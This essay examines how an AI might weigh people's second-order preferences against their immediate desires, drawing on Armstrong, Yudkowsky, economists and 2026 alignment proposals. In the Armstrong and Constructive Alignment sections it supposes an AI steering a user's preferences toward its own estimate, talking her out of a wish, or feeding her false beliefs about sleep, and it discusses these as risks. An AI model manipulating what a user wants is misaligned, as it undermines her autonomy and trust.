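Values can also count against each other. Armstrong handles this by taking the values in every possible order, letting each one adjust only those after it, and averaging the results. Suppose Ana's wish to be disciplined has a weight of 4, her wish to be spontaneous has a weight of 3, and each reduces the other's weight by half its own current weight. If discipline comes first, it stays at 4 and spontaneity falls to 3 − 2 = 1. If spontaneity comes first, it stays at 3 and discipline falls to 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The averages are 3.25 for discipline and 2 for spontaneity.

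Frankfurt's account gave an AI no way to choose between two sincere second-order volitions, whereas this procedure always produces an answer. It does so by counting every order of preference equally, though Ana has never said she regards them as equal. Armstrong says there is no real insight in this part of the mathematics.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the 2019 procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's strongest preference, with a weight of 20, is for a red cube to be in the cube bin and not the egg bin. The matching preference about eggs has a weight of 17. Two weaker preferences, about where things lie on the conveyor belt, have weights of 2 and 1. The robot also has two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter, and it removes both conveyor-belt preferences.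 The second is that the robot should treat cubes and eggs alike. It has a weight of 1, so it lowers the cube preference to 19 and raises the egg preference to 18, and the robot still cares more about cubes.

Under this rule, a meta-preference can cancel a weak desire but has little effect on a strong one. This helps keep a passing principle from overruling a person's deepest attachments. The rule works much less well for the unwilling addict, whose second-order volition matters to him precisely because his craving is strong.

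### Ana's evening under different rules

Suppose Ana's desire for the video has a weight of 6 and her desire for sleep a weight of 4. Her meta-preference has a strength m between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the weight on the video by (1 − m) and the weight on sleep by (1 + m). These numbers and this formula are illustrative and simpler than anything Armstrong uses. The last two columns show what an AI would choose for her under this weighted rule and under lexical priority.

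| Strength of the meta-preference (m) | Video | Sleep | Weighted rule | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Video | Video |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 4.4 | Video | Sleep |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Tie | Sleep |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | Sleep | Sleep |

Under the weighted rule, the AI switches from the video to sleep when m, the strength of Ana's meta-preference, rises above 0.2, the point where 6(1 − m) = 4(1 + m). In general, this threshold is the difference between the two weights divided by their sum. If the video had a weight of 9 and sleep a weight of 1, the AI would choose sleep only if m were above 0.8. Under lexical priority, the AI chooses sleep whenever m is above zero.

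Changing the formula slightly can also change the result. Suppose Ana's meta-preference only lowers the weight on the video and leaves the weight on sleep at 4. Sleep then overtakes the video at m = 1/3. At m = 0.25, the original formula favors sleep, 5 to 4.5, while the new one favors the video, 4.5 to 4. Ana's preferences are the same in both cases, and both formulas are reasonable ways to represent her wish that the next video tempted her less.

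The AI also needs a value for m. If it asks Ana to rate her wish out of ten and she says four, it still has to decide whether that means 0.4 and whether the number is comparable with the weights it inferred from her evenings. It could instead ask what she would give up. At noon, she might pay £5 a month to have a weaker craving, and at midnight she might pay £5 to be left alone. Armstrong wants the exchange rates between preferences to come from the person, but Ana's depend on the time of day. His method also computes her preferences around a particular moment, so somebody has to choose that moment or average over a longer period. A short period gives more weight to passing urges, while a long one allows more time for her preferences to drift or be influenced.

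The main practical advantage of lexical priority is that it needs no such scale. The AI has to know only that Ana has the wish and that no higher-order preference opposes it. But small errors then have serious consequences. If the AI mistook a joke for a second-order preference, or took her hope of being less tired for a wish about her desires, the mistaken preference would override everything she wanted at the lower level. If the AI used weights instead, a weak or doubtful wish would have only a small effect.

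### The people we wished we were

Armstrong's procedure starts from the meta-preferences that a person has now. Fifteen years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by acting on what humanity would want under better conditions, to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. Most of these conditions concern knowledge, faster thinking and growing up together. Another is that we "were more the people we wished we were". This condition, which Railton's test of the informed self lacks, brings in second-order preferences.

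Yudkowsky explains the clause with the example of Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up that reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that no such beings exist, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that what Fred wants, in the sense that matters, doesn't include killing Steve.

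This is more demanding than lexical priority, because Fred's second-order wish doesn't take priority just because it is second-order. The AI also predicts whether the wish would last once he was better informed, and whether he would be glad to have acted on it. For Ana, it would have to predict whether she would still want to be an early sleeper after a few months of being one.

Another clause is closer to Frankfurt's view. Under it, the AI should consider only the desires that a person would want it to consider. The unwilling addict would want his craving left out, so the calculation would exclude it.

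The order of these steps could matter greatly to Daniel, the man whose church taught him to wish he were not attracted to men. If the AI first imagines him knowing much more, he may give up that wish. If it first imagines him as he wishes to be, he no longer has the attraction and may see no reason to miss it. Both versions of Daniel could sincerely approve of the result.

Armstrong uses a thought experiment to show how repeatedly idealising oneself may go wrong. He imagines wanting to be more compassionate and becoming a version of himself who is, who then wants to be more compassionate still, and so on. Eventually he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally gets rid of humans because they damage mountains. Each step follows the wishes of the previous version, but the first Armstrong would be appalled. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the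 remedy is to tie every later version to what compassion meant to the first.

Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He calls the difficulty of explaining a result to the person as she is now "distance", and says it should weaken instructions to do something much more than warnings against doing it. For example, if our remote future selves would love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with it, but it may be a good reason not to destroy any. He also thinks a person helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. These limits seem sensible, but he presents them as provisional and says in the essay that it is already obsolete.

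### Arbitrary choices in the calculation

Armstrong makes many decisions by hand, including when to add preferences, when to take a minimum and how much weight to give his default method. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) compares this with the history of image recognition. Researchers spent a long time designing visual features and reasoning steps, then got much better results from large models with a lot of computing power and very few hand-designed parts. The critique suggests that a method for learning values might also do better with fewer hand-designed parts.

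Armstrong answers that image recognition researchers knew what they were aiming for. They could test a system on pictures whose contents they already knew and see whether a hand-made part helped. Nobody has a list of Ana's true wants to test against, and more data about her won't show whether the AI has simplified her too much. He therefore puts in some constraints by hand to avoid disasters. This answers the comparison fairly, but it also means no test score could show that he chose the right constraints.

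Armstrong is also content with a merely adequate result. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, this means that the result isn't disastrous by the person's present values, and that her strong values strongly influence it unless her other values firmly oppose them. Many different calculations might meet this standard. A more elegant method would be to revise a person's preferences until they all agree with her meta-preferences, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Armstrong objects that a person can easily reach it by having very simple preferences or caring about nothing. He would rather leave her preferences untidy than lose some that she values.

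This is a good defence against catastrophe, because nearly everyone strongly prefers not to be killed, and almost any way of adding preferences together will reflect that. It helps Ana much less. Neither going to sleep nor watching another video is a disaster, so both answers are adequate, and an arbitrary choice of formula determines what she does. That hardly matters for a single evening, but an assistant might use the same formula every night for ten years. Ana could override the default if she had a view about how to combine preferences, but most people have never thought about it.

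Another problem raised in the same critique is that people give bad advice about how to reason with their own preferences, and following some of it would be disastrous. Someone might sincerely say that a rational person never lets sentiment affect a decision, yet be miserable with an assistant that followed this principle. Weighting preferences offers some protection, since a silly principle can lower the weight on her affections without removing them. In the lexical scheme, the principle would override her affections unless she had a third-order preference against it.

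### Locking in meta-preferences that nobody has examined

Armstrong finds a utility function useful because it doesn't change, but critics of the agenda object to this. Many people's meta-preferences are ignorant, cruel or copied from others, and few people have examined theirs carefully. If a powerful AI computed what people want today and arranged the future to match, they might lose the chance to discover that they were wrong. Some critics add that if there are moral truths, humanity should learn how to recognise them before it makes its values permanent.

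Armstrong accepts part of this. His method removes or qualifies preferences that rest on false beliefs about the world, but a bigot's utility function will still be bigoted. He says he would give more weight to a person's ordinary preferences when their meta-preferences are terrible. This might protect Daniel's desire for love from his wish to be without that desire. But someone then has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible. Armstrong's first scheme was attractive partly because only Daniel could decide what counted as one of his biases.

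He also expects people's preferences to become fixed, whatever anyone does, once they can edit their own minds. He thinks it's better to begin from an adequate synthesis than to let values drift until they happen to settle. This prediction is about people who can rewrite themselves, so it isn't a reason for an assistant that manages Ana's phone to fix her preferences now. The assistant could repeat the calculation every month. Lock-in is a much more serious objection to an AI that controls a large part of the future or takes steps that nobody can reverse.

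The 2018 post allows more for a person's values to change. The AI estimates what weight the person would give each value in futures where she has thought about it and nobody has unduly influenced her. In Armstrong's example, a man is determined to become slim but will predictably tire of trying and accept his appetite, so the AI gives slimness a low weight from the start. This can work against second-order preferences, since people often abandon the demanding ones first. Ana's wish might disappear in the same way, and it would be hard to tell whether she had learned something or had just become exhausted.

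Averaging over a person's possible futures can also produce a weight that matches none of them. Suppose that Ana will end up giving early nights a weight of either 10 or 0, with equal probability. The AI uses the average, 5, which will be wrong in either case. If Ana also wants to agree with the AI's account of her, the AI has a reason to steer her towards 5, and Armstrong recognises that she might object to that.

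To address lock-in, Yudkowsky would include moral growth in the extrapolation and let the result replace the procedure. If extrapolated people didn't want an AI to follow their extrapolated wishes, the AI should turn into something they did want or shut itself down. He thinks this is better than writing down a few moral principles and hoping that the programmers chose well. His proposal leaves more open to change than Armstrong's utility function, but the programmers still choose the procedure that decides what people would want, and a mistake in that procedure could affect how the AI judges whether anyone objects.

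### Whether there is anything to check the answer against

Ana may not have a definite set of true preferences for a machine to find. If she doesn't, we can't say that the weighted rule was right about her preferences and lexical priority was wrong. Armstrong agrees, and says he is constructing a utility function for her, not discovering one. In a later comment, he describes the change as moving from aligning an AI with people's actual but idealised values to having it construct "reasonable extensions" of their values. Yudkowsky said something similar about his own proposal in June 2004, when he denied that humanity's collective volition was an external thing that an independent AI would try to satisfy.

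Some answers are better than others even though none is the correct one. We can reject a synthesis that ignores something Ana cares about deeply, or that changes completely when we reword one question. For this reason, Armstrong intends the work to be experimental, with people checking the outcomes by their present preferences. These checks can catch gross errors, but we can't use them to decide whether the right strength for Ana's wish is 0.15 or 0.25, even though she goes to bed only at 0.25.

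The most natural check is to ask Ana whether she accepts the result, but people may reject any result a machine gives them. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he expects most people to reject a synthesis or want to change it "pretty much just because it was synthesized", and he considers this a perfectly reasonable meta-preference. He knows of no way to include it in the calculation. Changing the calculation would not satisfy someone who wishes the AI had not done it at all.

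In the 2018 post, he suggests that if someone would object equally to every result, the AI might as well ignore the objection, but if she objects to some results more than others, the AI can try to reduce her objection. This is a sensible way to compare formulas but a bad way to decide whether to use any of them on her. If Ana objects equally to every version of an assistant that rules on her desires, she may not want such an assistant at all.

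### What researchers have built

The most complete worked example of Armstrong's synthesis is still an imaginary robot. He wrote its preferences himself because he couldn't find a suitable agent in the machine-learning literature, and he hoped someone would later replace it with a real one. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the full procedure on actual people. In 2019, Armstrong estimated about a 10 percent chance that the agenda would work as a route to safe AI, and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches.

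His own later work continues the part of the agenda that extends preferences to unfamiliar cases. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, he discusses "model splintering", which happens when the concepts that define a goal stop fitting the world. Physicists faced something similar when they gave up the ether, the substance they had thought carried light, and had to extend their older results into a new framework. This work doesn't settle how much a second-order preference should count against a first-order one in a familiar case like Ana's.

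More recently, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz et al., 2026) tested a method for a related task, which is to describe in ordinary language what a preference model has inferred about someone and to edit those inferences. In head-to-head comparisons, participants preferred the method's profiles and judged its predictions more accurate. Such a profile could help Ana correct an AI that had misunderstood her. But if it predicted that she would watch until one in the morning, she could agree that the prediction was accurate and still wish it were false.

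A direct test would start with people who, like Ana, often fail to act on a clear second-order preference. Researchers could compute what each person wants under several rules, let an assistant follow one of the rules for some weeks, and then ask whether the person wants to keep it. They would need to ask at more than one time of day.

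## The view that second-order preferences should limit or inform an AI, not rank desires for it

When someone's choices are inconsistent, as when Ana gives one answer at noon and another at midnight, many economists try to reconstruct what she would have chosen if she had paid full attention, known all the facts and had complete self-control. They count the result as her true preference and treat choices that differ from it as mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to believe people have such preferences. If they are right, there may be no complete ranking of Ana's desires for an AI to find. Her second-order preferences could still limit what the AI may do or serve as evidence of what she cares about.

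### The rational agent inside

The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the economists' method "preference purification". To purify two inconsistent choices, we have to decide which was the mistake, and this is often hard. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just received the mug and were deciding whether to sell it valued it at $7.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

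Another experiment, by Read and van Leeuwen, more closely resembles Ana's evenings. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The hour of choosing shouldn't matter, but we can't conclude from this that the apple was the right choice.

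Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, and change nothing else about him. The improved Joe knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But facts and logic may not settle how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth. If his reasoning leaves the two unranked, he makes no error by taking the one in front. If we insisted that a rational person must rank everything, Joe would have to make up a preference, and we would have no way of knowing which one.

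Purification therefore seems to assume that each of us contains a perfectly rational agent, and that our psychology distorts this agent's decisions before we act on them. Some economists might identify this agent with what Kahneman describes as slow, reflective thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking evolved later than fast thinking and mainly supports it, so we have no reason to expect slow thinking alone to produce complete and consistent preferences.

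*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, roughly how someone reasons, from structural rationality, roughly whether her attitudes fit together. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for an imaginary creature that always chooses well.) If purifying Ana's preferences only means making them fit together, we needn't suppose that anybody inside her is doing the reasoning. This is a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent, but it doesn't help much with Joe, because he would be consistent whether he always took the fruit or always took the cake.

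Hausman also replied to the criticism. In their response, *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticized.

### How far the criticism reaches

Ana has told us that she wishes she preferred sleep, so an economist doesn't have to reconstruct a hidden preference from her choices. The argument about Joe gives us no reason to think she is wrong, and Infante and colleagues allow that a model of two competing systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as overpaying for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing.

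But what people say about themselves also depends on irrelevant circumstances. When people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. Ana may wish most strongly for early nights after a tiring morning, or after reading an article about sleep. If an AI treats her answer at noon as her rational self's answer just because she is calm when she gives it, the AI is again assuming that there is a rational agent inside her.

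Even careful reflection may create an answer instead of uncovering one. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice rules out having both preferences. He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets and saw that both choices depended on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, reversed his second preference, and said he had corrected an error.

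Savage had something like a second-order preference, since he wanted his preferences to obey his axioms. This gave him a reason to change one of his two conflicting preferences, but no reason to change the second rather than the first. He decided by consulting his taste on a third question, about which he felt more confident. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they doubt that his was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Similarly, if Ana thinks about her evenings and decides in favor of sleep, the decision is hers, and an AI can respect it without claiming that she preferred sleep all along.

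The criticism most weakens the step from a few stated wishes to a ranking of everything. Suppose a doctor has to treat an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey contradict one another. Infante and colleagues think the doctor might reasonably turn the answers into a consistent model to act on, which they call "regularisation". They object only if she claims to have found what the patient really thought. Their objection doesn't apply to Armstrong's weighting of preferences, because he makes no such claim. But if the patient woke up and disagreed with the model, the doctor couldn't tell him that he was wrong about his own preferences. Similarly, if Ana objects to a ranking that an AI has constructed for her, the AI can't tell her that she is wrong about hers.

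### Meta-preferences as limits on what an AI may do

An AI that doesn't rank Ana's desires can still avoid setting them against each other. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose limits of this kind in *Constructive Alignment*, a January 2026 workshop paper. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The identity layer includes preferences about which motives should govern one's actions, including the kind Frankfurt described. All four layers change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

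They represent this with five quantities at each moment t. The state of the world is x_t, the person's layered preferences are θ_t, and her beliefs about the world are b_t. The AI's action is a_t, and m_t is the design of the interaction. For Ana, a_t might be the choice of the next video, and m_t would include whether it starts by itself. Together these determine the probabilities of what comes next:

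(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

In the usual approach, an AI maximises a fixed reward outside this equation. Here Ana's preferences are part of what changes, so the AI can affect what she will want as well as whether she gets it. The separate term for design also helps show who is responsible. If autoplay keeps Ana awake, improving the algorithm that picks the videos may not help, because the designers chose autoplay.

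The AI tries to increase its estimate of the person's well-being over a whole course of events, or trajectory, written τ. But it may use only policies that satisfy a set of "meta-preferences". Kanwal and Tran take the term from Franklin and colleagues, but they use it for conditions that a policy must meet. The first of these, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers:

J_coh(τ) = Σ γ^t · D_coh(θ_t, s_t), with J_coh(τ) ≤ ε_coh

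D_coh measures how much the layers conflict over what to do at time t, given s_t, which consists of the state of the world and the person's beliefs. The factor γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε_coh is the maximum total conflict the rule allows.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose we look only at Ana's short-term wants and her identity, and measure disagreement as the difference between the probabilities of watching the next video that each implies. We add up the disagreement over seven nights with γ = 1 and set the tolerance at 3.

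| Policy | Short-term wants | Identity | Gap per night | Week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay, with the most tempting videos | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| No autoplay, and duller videos after eleven | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| A plain alphabetical list of videos | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Only the policy with duller videos is admissible. It makes sense to rule out autoplay, but it is strange to rule out the alphabetical list, which does nothing to tempt Ana. She already likes videos more than she wants to. Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as the amount of disagreement the system may *induce*, but their formula counts all disagreement. A better version would subtract the disagreement Ana would have had anyway. If the list is the baseline, autoplay adds 1.4 over the week and the duller videos remove 0.7.

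Unlike the weights in the last section, this limit has no effect until Ana's conflict reaches the tolerance, and no amount of enjoyment can make up for exceeding it. Below the limit, the AI can choose whatever it expects to be best for her, which might be another episode. With a tolerance of 3, autoplay would be acceptable on four nights of the week if there were no conflict on the other three. With a tolerance of 5, it would be acceptable every night. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much weight to give Ana's wish, but must still decide how much conflict she should have to put up with.

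Reflective endorsement, the second condition, concerns how the person will look back on what happened:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

T is the end of the period, and θ_T is the person's preferences at that point. D_refl, her dissatisfaction, is high if she would, by those preferences, have preferred another readily available course of events. A policy is admissible only if D_refl stays within a tolerance, ε_refl.

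The result for Ana depends heavily on the choice of T. At eight the next morning, she may wish she had gone to bed. On Saturday, when she discusses the series with her friends, she may be glad she finished it. A year later, she may have forgotten the series and remember only being tired. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the test depends on the horizon and mention judging over a longer window as an alternative. The test also gives no special weight to the wish Ana has now. If she no longer has that wish at T, it doesn't count, even if the AI talked her out of it.

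Their other conditions give some protection against that. Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the AI may move someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. Under epistemic integrity, the AI must not increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences, so it couldn't keep Ana watching by letting her believe that five hours' sleep is plenty. Under the last condition, empowerment, the AI should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, perhaps by offering a lock that she can remove.

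The designers chose all five conditions, and Ana may not share them. Someone might like that her ambition never fully overcomes her laziness, and object to an AI that tried to reconcile the two. Kanwal and Tran present the conditions as one possible set, based on normative choices that they want to make explicit. A designer could also let Ana write her own limits, such as "never start a video by yourself after eleven". This would use her second-order preference more directly than measuring the distance between her layers, and the AI would have to infer much less about what she wants.

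A simpler limit would allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran discuss such a proposal by Carroll and colleagues, and object that doing nothing always passes this test and may often be the only policy that does. Ana's preferences at midnight would rule out any help she had asked for at noon. Kanwal and Tran's own conditions allow more because they tolerate some conflict and regret.

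The paper is a formal sketch and reports no experiments. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure disagreement, where to set the tolerances and what to use as a baseline. The AI would also have to infer Ana's layers from what she says and does. Nobody yet knows whether a system could estimate the numbers in the table accurately enough for the limits to be meaningful.

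### Preferences as evidence of values and reasons

We might also treat what Ana wants, at either level, as evidence of her underlying values and reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* holds that people construct their preferences from these, so an AI that learns only the preferences doesn't learn why people have them.

A standard formula in machine learning shows what gets lost. Many systems that infer preferences from behaviour assume that people are "Boltzmann rational", which means that the probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility:

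P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The parameter β measures how reliably someone picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high β they choose the better option almost every time. Suppose Ana watches the next video on eight nights out of ten and sleeps on the other two. With β = 1, the formula implies that the video is worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more to her than sleep. It counts the two early nights as noise, although they may be the only nights she did what she wished. The formula gives the same number whether she stays up because the evening is her only time alone or because she can't put the phone down.

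The paper suggests several richer models. One allows incomplete preferences, so that an AI can record that Ana values both rest and fun without inventing a rate at which she would trade one for the other. This suits Joe and probably most people. But an AI that leaves the two unranked still has to do something at midnight. The paper argues that it should meet the normative standards appropriate to its role, rather than maximise the satisfaction of a person's preferences, and that the people with a stake in that role should agree on the standards.

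The standards for a system with one narrow task come from that task. A music player can play the song Ana asks for without considering whether she wishes she had better taste. The standard for a general assistant is what a good assistant would do. If Ana asked a human assistant at noon to get her off her phone by eleven that night, and then at midnight asked for another episode, a good assistant would probably remind her once of what she had said and then put the episode on. He would take her second-order preference seriously without enforcing it, and he wouldn't need to know which of the two requests reflected her real self.

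This approach is attractive because the conflict has no correct solution, and it matches how we treat adults who ask us for help. But people disagree about what good assistants do. Odysseus would have dismissed a sailor who reminded him of his orders once and then untied him. A video company might say that its app's role is to entertain, and that entertainers don't send the audience home. Requiring agreement among everyone affected lets Ana object to the company's view, but it also lets other people help decide how much her wish counts. The role could be defined so that she chooses between an assistant who reminds and one who insists, but the standard would then depend on her second-order preferences after all.

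### Asking people which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to collect values from people directly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for catching up with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she cares about for its own sake. The researchers record each value on a "values card" as a short list of what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice.

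They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4, a language model, then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what was good about the rule or asked about a time when the participant had lived by it. 97 percent of participants arrived at a card.

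Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". The researchers call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance the old one against something it left out. When a majority agreed that a move was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The result, which they call a "moral graph", had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle.

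To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. A value ranks higher if people judge it wiser than other values that rank highly. In the abortion case, a language model picked out 60 conversations with participants who had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, "informed autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of these conversations. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple count of votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find people with relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though the result concerns only one value in one scenario.

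Participants liked the process, and 89.1 percent felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89 percent thought their value's position was fair. These figures measure opinions of the interview and the graph. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants could not judge its behavior.

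The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test for this by also showing some participants the same move in reverse. If many people said the character had become wiser in both directions, the votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than wisdom.

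Judging a value wiser, in this sense, differs from having a second-order preference because the new value must keep or improve on what mattered about the old one. Ana could want to prefer sleep for no reason. Suppose an interviewer asks what she pays attention to when she stays up, and she says that midnight is the only time when nobody wants anything from her. She might then agree that looking for time alone when she isn't exhausted would be wiser. An assistant could help by holding her friends' messages between seven and nine, which neither her clicks nor her wish to prefer sleep would have suggested. If she watches because of a craving, however, a better account of her values may not change what she does at midnight.

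The study didn't test this use of the method. Participants said how a chatbot should answer a stranger's question, and the graph combined their judgements. If most of them thought it wiser to go to bed early than to stay up late, that would hardly show how Ana should spend her evenings.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea beyond AI systems to companies, markets and governments. They call for "thick models of value", which record why someone values a thing and how it connects to her other values. A preference ordering can show that Ana ranks health above wealth, but not that she wants to be healthy so she can be there for her children. Edelman and colleagues also want these models to separate values from other influences on choice, including addictions, fads and mere tastes.

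They also object to repairing preference models by adding preferences about preferences. They argue that such repairs rely on judgements the model can't supply, such as what counts as full information or as a distorting condition. They are right, which is why the formulas in the last section needed so many decisions by hand. But thick models rely on outside judgements too, since somebody has to decide which criteria are part of living well and which are only means to it. Edelman and colleagues openly say that we should take a stance on this. Filtering out tastes is also risky. Ana's fondness for crime dramas may not express anything she would call a value, but an assistant that ignored it would recommend shows she finds dull.

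Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few existing implementations. The moral graph is their main worked example.

### What developers have written down

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses a second-order attitude as a limit. It says that relying on Claude can be fine, but that it matters whether people would endorse this reliance on reflection. One person who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while another may want to learn and be harmed by having the work done for her. Claude doesn't have to rank everything the user wants, but it should consider whether she would approve of how she is coming to depend on it.

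The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec approach the user's longer-term interests less directly. They say the assistant is there to help people, not to flatter them, and they forbid it to steer people towards an agenda of its own. If Ana asks at midnight whether one more episode will hurt, an assistant that follows the rule against flattery shouldn't say "no" just to please her. That rule doesn't depend on what she wishes she wanted, so it would apply equally to her night-owl neighbour.

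The reliance rule doesn't specify when the user should reflect, which matters for someone like Ana. Edelman and colleagues make a similar but more general complaint about values written as plain text. In their example, a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam, and the AI has been instructed to be helpful. Giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, and explaining the ideas without giving the answers could all count as helpful. A rule about reflective endorsement does better because it at least identifies a relevant fact, which is what the student would think of the help afterwards, though the AI usually has to guess this.

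Publishing a rule also doesn't show that models follow it. In constitutional AI, as Klingefjord and colleagues describe it, a language model uses written principles to compare possible answers, and developers then train the assistant on those comparisons. The principles influence how the assistant tends to behave, but it may still break them. To check the reliance rule, researchers would need to find out separately what users endorse on reflection and compare that with how the assistant treated them. Transcripts alone wouldn't be enough, because a programmer who wants to learn and one who only wants the code may type the same request.

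## Whether people have stable second-order preferences

Whether an AI obeys Ana's second-order preference, weighs it or treats it as a limit, she must have one that the AI can measure. She must also have the same one next month, unless something has given her a reason to change it. Philosophers can stipulate that the addicts and smokers in their examples have stable, measurable second-order preferences. Experimenters have seldom tested whether real people do, and most of the evidence that might support this comes from studies of self-control with other aims.

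These studies are easy to misread as evidence of second-order preferences. We need a second-order preference to explain a finding only if first-order preferences that compete, change during the day or rest on a mistake can't explain it. Such first-order preferences can explain much of the human behaviour that looks like that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

### Choosing a rule before seeing the choices

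The closest thing to a direct test is research on the axioms of decision theory, the rules that a consistent person's choices are supposed to satisfy. Morgenbesser broke one of these rules when he switched from apple to blueberry pie after learning that there was also cherry. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) examined whether people want to follow such rules and what they do when they learn they have broken them.

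Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each saw rules drawn as diagrams, in which coloured circles stood for lotteries paying between $0 and $30. Without knowing which lotteries the circles stood for, the participant decided whether to let each rule make a choice for her or to make the choice herself. These decisions could affect her pay. If she adopted Morgenbesser's rule and a dice roll selected it for payment, she would choose her favourite of three lotteries, and the rule would then choose that lottery again from a pair. If she had declined the rule, she would choose from the pair herself.

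Participants adopted the six standard axioms about 85 percent of the time. They adopted the opposite rules, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A, only about 10 percent of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything or avoiding the effort of choosing.

Participants next made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken the axioms. One example offers a 20 percent chance of $10, a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7. The last is worse than the first, and may make the first look good by comparison. Someone might choose the $10 lottery from all three but switch to the $6 lottery when the $7 one is removed. Participants who had adopted an axiom broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to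 chance. An AI that saw only these choices couldn't have told who wanted to follow the axiom.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant the rules she had adopted beside the choices in which she broke them. She could change her choices, give up the rules, do both or do neither.

| What participants did | Standard axioms (468 violations) | Opposite rules (124 violations) |
|---|---|---|
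| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

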